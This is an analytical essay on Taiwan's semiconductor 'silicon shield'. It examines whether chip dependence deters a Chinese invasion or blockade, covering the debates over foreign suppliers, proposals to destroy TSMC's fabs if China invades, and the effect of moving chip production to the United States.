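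Taiwan's leaders have adopted the idea that chip production protects the island. President Tsai Ing-wen called the industry a "silicon shield" in 2021, and many Taiwanese call TSMC the "sacred mountain that protects the nation". Her successor, Lai Ching-te, said in October that the world would rely more on Taiwan as demand for AI grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026).

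McCallion, in a paper for Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer military commitments, suggests that belief in the shield has helped to keep Taiwan's defence spending low. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that the island was irreplaceable in the AI supply chain for the foreseeable future but that underinvestment in defence would be concerning (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). The government proposed a defence budget of about 3.3% of GDP for 2026, compared with around 2% in 2021, though the newer figure uses a broader definition of defence spending.

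### Whether losing chips would stop Beijing

In 2022 China appeared to depend enormously on Taiwan's fabs. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) put Chinese companies' output at about 6% of the chips China's electronics industry needed, and TSMC's share of the shortfall at 70%. The 70% is probably too high, because China also buys huge numbers of memory chips from South Korea, but China undoubtedly depended on Taiwan's chips.

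That stake has since shrunk a great deal for AI chips, because American controls have stopped most of TSMC's advanced work for Chinese AI companies. It has shrunk much less for ordinary chips, which Chinese factories still import from Taiwan in vast numbers. China's economy is more exposed to losing these chips than the American economy is.

A war or a full blockade would cut China off from these chips. In a quarantine, Chinese officials could let through shipments to the mainland and delay those to the United States. China would risk far less that way, so fear of losing chips is a weaker restraint on a quarantine than on an invasion. In a May 2026 interview, *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, Freymann says Beijing has options "well short of invasion" that could devastate both Taiwan and the world economy.

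Many critics object that Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are political. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the Communist Party considered unification essential to China's "rejuvenation" long before anyone built large AI models, and that Xi has linked his own legacy to it. At their meeting in Beijing in May, Xi warned Trump that mishandling "the Taiwan question" could lead to conflict, according to Chinese state media.

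McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that this misunderstands deterrence. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded, because the expected costs have been higher than the benefits. Chips can affect that balance without being the motive. In simplified form, an attack looks worthwhile to Beijing if

V + G + D > W + L

- V is the political value of ruling Taiwan, compared with leaving things as they are.
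- G is the value of any fabs that China captures in working order.
- D is the value of depriving the United States of chips.
- L is the cost to China of losing Taiwan's chips itself.
- W is every other cost of the war, including casualties, sanctions and the risk of fighting the United States.

Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers can illustrate the reply. Suppose V is 100, W is 95, and G and D are zero. Beijing would attack if chips played no part, but a loss of 10 from losing Taiwan's chips would deter it, even though the political motive is ten times as large. With the same chip loss, Beijing would still attack if W were 60, and if W were 150 it would not attack even without the chip loss. So the shield can matter even if Beijing's motives are almost entirely political, but only when the decision is close.

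Chinese leaders have sometimes weighed the disadvantages of taking Taiwan. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that unification could wait a hundred years and that he would not want Taiwan back then because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. But the long peace is weak evidence for the silicon shield in particular, because China also refrained from invading in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, when Taiwan had no chip industry worth protecting.

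The Council on Foreign Relations adds that Chinese regulators would hardly consider banning local companies from using TSMC if Xi wanted Taiwan for its fabs. This is reasonable evidence that capturing the fabs is not his main aim. But a ban would also weaken deterrence, because China would lose less in a war if it no longer used TSMC.

### Whether the United States would fight for the chips

The United States clearly depends on Taiwan's chips for AI, but it is much less clear that fighting would preserve the supply. In the CSIS war games, Taiwan lost enough electricity to interrupt chip production even when American convoys got through, and an invasion would stop the fabs within days.

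Addison's comparison with Kuwait is weakest here because a badly damaged fab would take years to replace. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and crews put out the last fire about eight months after the war. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. The United States would have a better economic reason to break a blockade that left the fabs intact, because chip shipments could resume within weeks or months.

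Beijing may nevertheless expect the United States to fight, and that expectation deters an attack. American presidents have sent warships towards Taiwan in several past crises. Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet in June 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded. Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in 1996, after China had fired missiles into the waters around the island. Addison thought Clinton was warning China not to disrupt Taiwan's exports, but that cannot have been Truman's purpose. The United States had, and still has, other reasons to protect Taiwan, including the island's position in East Asia and American promises to allies.

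Chips could strengthen those reasons. The Stimson Center calls the shield an advantage that substantially raises the risks of attacking Taiwan, but warns that it does not make the island invincible. Washington deliberately leaves its intentions unclear, so it is unknown how much the chips add to the chance of American intervention.

### The foreign suppliers behind TSMC

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept that economic dependence can deter a war but think most accounts of the silicon shield describe the wrong kind. They argue roughly as follows:

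1. Conquest pays when the invader can use what it captures, such as oil, gas or farmland.
2. A leading-edge fab works only with continuing supplies from abroad, including Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software.
3. Conquering Taiwan would not give China control of those suppliers.
4. China would therefore lose the chips and could not replace them by running the fabs itself.

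They write that China would have a good reason to invade if TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs. They call the foreign network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers overlapped their shields.

Their argument differs from the older theory that countries which trade heavily will avoid war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large energy trade with Europe, and it found other buyers with manageable disruption. Pham and Scholten also draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A dependent country that expects to lose access may go to war to secure what it needs. The standard example is Japan, which seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, after the United States cut off its oil in 1941. Copeland's theory implies that US export controls could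 raise the risk of war, because they give Beijing good reason to expect less access to advanced chips. Pham and Scholten would answer that China could not run captured fabs the way Japan could pump captured oil.

#### Their study of past crises

The two researchers tested their theory in a journal article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which covers all international crises and examines which ones escalated. The 2023 conference paper with the same title explains the new variable, which measures how much traded goods depend on inputs from other countries. Under this measure, a barrel of crude oil and a processor of the same value count as very different kinds of trade.

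The method is qualitative comparative analysis. In its simplest form, researchers record whether each of several conditions was present in each case, group together the cases with the same combination, and check how regularly an outcome follows. One basic measure is

consistency = cases with the combination and the outcome / all cases with the combination

As a hypothetical example, if 18 of 20 crises involving countries that shared complex supply chains did not escalate, the consistency would be 0.9. The method suits questions where several causes work together and there are too few cases for ordinary statistics.

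The study found that trade through complex supply chains on the whole promotes peace. It also warned that reshoring (bringing production back home) could unintentionally harm peace. Pham and Scholten illustrated the mechanism with a case study of chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

The result supports their theory only in general terms. Countries that share complex supply chains also tend to be rich and to have political ties, which could explain much of the peace between them. Few past crises probably involved anything as hard to replace as an EUV machine. The case study is also inconclusive, because any theory of deterrence would fit the fact that China has not attacked.

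McKinney also disputes the theory, because he thinks Chinese engineers would eventually get captured fabs working well enough, as they did with older lithography machines. Reliance on foreign suppliers would then not necessarily mean a lasting loss for Beijing. Pham and Scholten have the better case for the first few years, because a leading-edge fab needs so many foreign parts and materials. McKinney's argument is stronger if Chinese leaders think in decades.

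Pham and Scholten show why G in the inequality above should be close to zero. They do much less to rule out an attack meant to keep the chips from the United States, because a fab that no longer works would serve that purpose as well as one that China controls.

### The fabs as a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, consider an attack of that kind. Powers-Riggs works at CSIS and Bresnick at Georgetown University. Their reasoning has five steps:

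1. Export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, so it has less to lose if the fabs stop.
2. The American lead in AI depends largely on those same chips.
3. Chinese leaders may come to believe that the United States is close to a decisive advantage in AI.
4. Stopping Taiwan's exports would slow American developers and give China a chance to catch up.
5. This opportunity will shrink as TSMC's foreign plants become more independent, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect before 2030.

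China would then have a reason to act in the next few years. The period is already tense. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick qualify this argument, expecting political considerations to remain the most important for Beijing, with AI as an additional incentive. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about its forces. Beijing appears to focus on using AI in areas such as robotics, so they think it may regard talk of artificial general intelligence as hype. Xi's view of the technology is unknown.

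An attack that stopped production of American AI accelerators would also cut off the ordinary chips that Chinese factories still buy from Taiwan. Beijing would accept that loss only if it cared more about slowing American AI than about protecting its own manufacturing.

Beijing would also have to believe that an attack would hold back American AI. American companies would keep the accelerators they already had, and a two-year cutoff would probably shrink the US lead in computing power without ending it. If Beijing feared an American breakthrough within months, stopping new chips might come too late. The incentive to attack is greatest if Chinese leaders expect decisive American gains in a few years and think those gains will require far more chips than the United States has now.

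Forecasts have moved earlier since the article appeared, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Earlier dates make the contest look more urgent but leave less time for a cutoff to affect it. Chinese leaders' views of such forecasts matter more than the forecasts' accuracy.

Public statements from China offer little direct support for an attack to deny chips to America. The clearest ones concern capturing the fabs:

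- In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist who had worked in the research office of China's State Council, called for seizing TSMC to secure the country's industry, according to McKinney. She was discussing how China should respond if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.
- Later that year the columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible springboard for China's economic transformation.

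Neither was stating government policy, and McKinney concedes that two examples do not settle the question. But they show that some prominent Chinese writers count the fabs as a benefit of taking Taiwan, a belief that Pham and Scholten think foreign suppliers should dispel. Beijing would probably not announce a plan to attack the fabs, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that nobody is considering one.

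### Threatening to destroy the fabs

In late 2021, before the broad American controls on AI chips, two American academics, McKinney and Harris (2021), proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan ensure its fabs could never benefit China. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris doubted that American forces could still reliably defeat an invasion. An unnamed Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to succeed in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. The plan was very optimistic, and the account of it comes from that analyst alone.

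McKinney and Harris therefore wanted to deter an invasion by making victory do China more harm than good (deterrence by punishment), rather than by preventing victory (deterrence by denial). Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. To make the threat believable, it might build a mechanism that would destroy the facilities automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States would plan to evacuate chip engineers and lead an embargo on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also announce plans to fire missiles at SMIC's fab in Shanghai.

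McKinney and Harris also suggested preparing for guerrilla resistance in Taiwan and hinting that Japan, South Korea and Australia might develop nuclear weapons after an invasion. At the same time, Washington would assure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence, to make the status quo easier for China to accept. They did not expect any single punishment to be enough. They admitted that their strategy meant accepting that China could probably conquer the island, and that Taiwan would have to plan the destruction of its own most valuable industry.

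#### The replies

Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying TSMC if China invaded. The head of the National Security Bureau said in October 2022 that nobody needed to blow up the company, because it could not operate without foreign suppliers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made a similar point that summer when he told CNN that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable". In May 2023 the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States destroy TSMC. McKinney objects that he and Harris never proposed that Washington act alone, and he blames a Chinese disinformation campaign that usually failed to mention that the proposal applied only if China invaded. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office also published a long rebuttal.

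The former US defence official Michèle Flournoy argued that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would do enormous economic damage even without demolition. He is largely right about the first year, since an invasion would stop production even if the fabs survived. Demolition would matter more afterwards, because intact fabs might restart within months and destroyed ones could not.

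The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also objected that Taiwan's armed forces would need TSMC's chips for missiles. This seems a minor problem in a short war, because a new wafer takes months to become finished chips. The article instead proposed a chip embargo on China, which would keep the fabs intact but leave Beijing some hope of getting them to work.

A harder problem is whether Taiwan would carry out its threat to destroy the fabs. After a successful invasion, doing so would hurt millions of Taiwanese and come too late to prevent the invasion. Beijing might expect the government to change its mind at the last moment. An automatic trigger would remove that choice, but it could also go off by mistake. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would add up to about 10% over a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10), which is a large risk for the main source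 of the world's AI chips.

McKinney thinks ASML's reported ability to disable its EUV machines remotely is a better version of his idea. An operator would be less likely to trigger it by accident, and it would involve ASML and the Dutch government as well as Taiwan. He worries that China could block the signal, because only 15 undersea cables connect Taiwan to the internet and the satellite service Taiwan has arranged is fairly easy to jam.

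McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to destroy the iron-ore mines on which German industry relied, and Germany never invaded. But Sweden was also selling Germany millions of tonnes of ore a year, so Germany could get what it needed without invading. Taiwan can no longer offer China the same access to AI chips, because American rules forbid most of those sales.

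McKinney recognises part of this problem when he writes that the more chips the United States withholds from China in peacetime, the smaller the shock when a war cuts off the rest. The controls create a greater difficulty if Beijing wants to slow American AI, because a threat to destroy TSMC would then be a threat to do what China wanted, without China having to bomb the fabs itself. "Broken nest" makes most sense against an attacker that hopes to capture the industry or depends heavily on its chips, and it could backfire against one that mainly wants to stop Nvidia from using the fabs.

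### What moving production abroad changes

Taiwan's government is trying to limit how much chip production moves to the United States. After TSMC announced another $100 billion of American investment in July, the Cabinet promised to keep the most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reported that Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin had said two weeks earlier that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan. Trump, however, says he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term.

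Many Taiwanese fear that Washington will lose interest in protecting them once it has its own fabs. The Stimson Center reports that some prominent Americans openly say Taiwan's fate will be unimportant then. It thinks such talk undermines pro-American politicians in Taiwan and helps those who favour Beijing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that Taiwan's dominance in chips can also be used against it, because it invites American tariffs and demands for concessions.

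On the other hand, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that China would gain less by stopping production in Taiwan if the United States could get enough chips elsewhere. American dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a reason to defend the island, but it also gives Beijing a reason to strike it.

Let s be the share of America's new AI chips that comes from Taiwan, and let D be what Beijing would gain by stopping all of them if s were 1. Let p be the chance that the United States would fight, which may rise with s, and K the cost to China of that fight. The part of Beijing's calculation that depends on s is then

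s × D − p × K

Suppose that moving all production abroad would lower the chance of American intervention by 10 percentage points. China could no longer slow American AI by attacking Taiwan, but the harm it expected from an attack would fall by a tenth of the harm of a war with the United States. The move would make an attack less attractive only if Beijing valued slowing American AI more than it feared that added risk of war. Such a war would be extremely harmful to China, so Beijing would have to value slowing American AI very highly. If chips raised the chance of intervention by just one percentage point, the threshold would be a hundredth of the harm of war instead of a tenth, and moving production would be much more likely to reduce the danger.

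This leaves out at least one effect that favours relocation. A United States with its own supply of chips could fight for longer, and China would find it harder to force concessions by threatening Taiwan's exports. An American promise to help Taiwan might then be more believable, even though the United States would have less at stake economically.

Factories outside Taiwan will probably finish few accelerators before late 2028, and only a minority of them for some years after that. In the meantime the United States will remain dependent on Taiwan, and Beijing will see from each new factory announcement that the dependence is temporary. Relocating production could therefore increase the danger of an attack for a few years before reducing it. Finishing the American packaging plants sooner would shorten that period.

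Pham and Scholten's warning about reshoring seems to apply more to Chinese self-sufficiency than to new fabs in Arizona. An American fab still needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and moving a TSMC production line to Phoenix would not help China run the lines left in Tainan. But if China learned to make its own lithography machines and chemicals, it would lose less by attacking and might be able to run captured fabs.

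In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026), a China specialist who opposes intervention, fears that TSMC's Arizona plants will make the United States more willing to defend Taiwan. Most people who discuss the plants ask whether they will make it less willing. Goldstein writes that domestic factories should in theory make the country safer by reducing its reliance on foreign suppliers, but that TSMC's investment could come to look like "a large bribe" that gives Americans a bigger economic interest in the company and draws them into a war. He argues that protecting fabs in Taiwan cannot justify fighting a highly motivated nuclear power close to its own coast.

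Goldstein's fear has some basis, because the Arizona fabs will depend on TSMC's engineers in Taiwan for years, and American states and companies that benefit from the fabs may lobby for Taiwan. But an investor who wanted Washington to defend the fabs in Taiwan would do better not to build in Arizona, because the plants there will eventually give the United States an alternative.

Goldstein's case against fighting for chips is stronger. The war would probably stop the supply it was meant to save, and it could cost far more than the chips are worth. Addison predicted that the United States would fight, while Goldstein argues that it should not, so both could be right. Goldstein's argument also leaves open whether the United States should defend Taiwan for other reasons, such as its democracy or the security of Japan. But if Chinese leaders concluded that Washington agreed with him about the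 chips, they would have less reason to fear American intervention. To deter an attack, Taiwan would then have to rely more on its own defences and on China's fear of losing its own chip supply.
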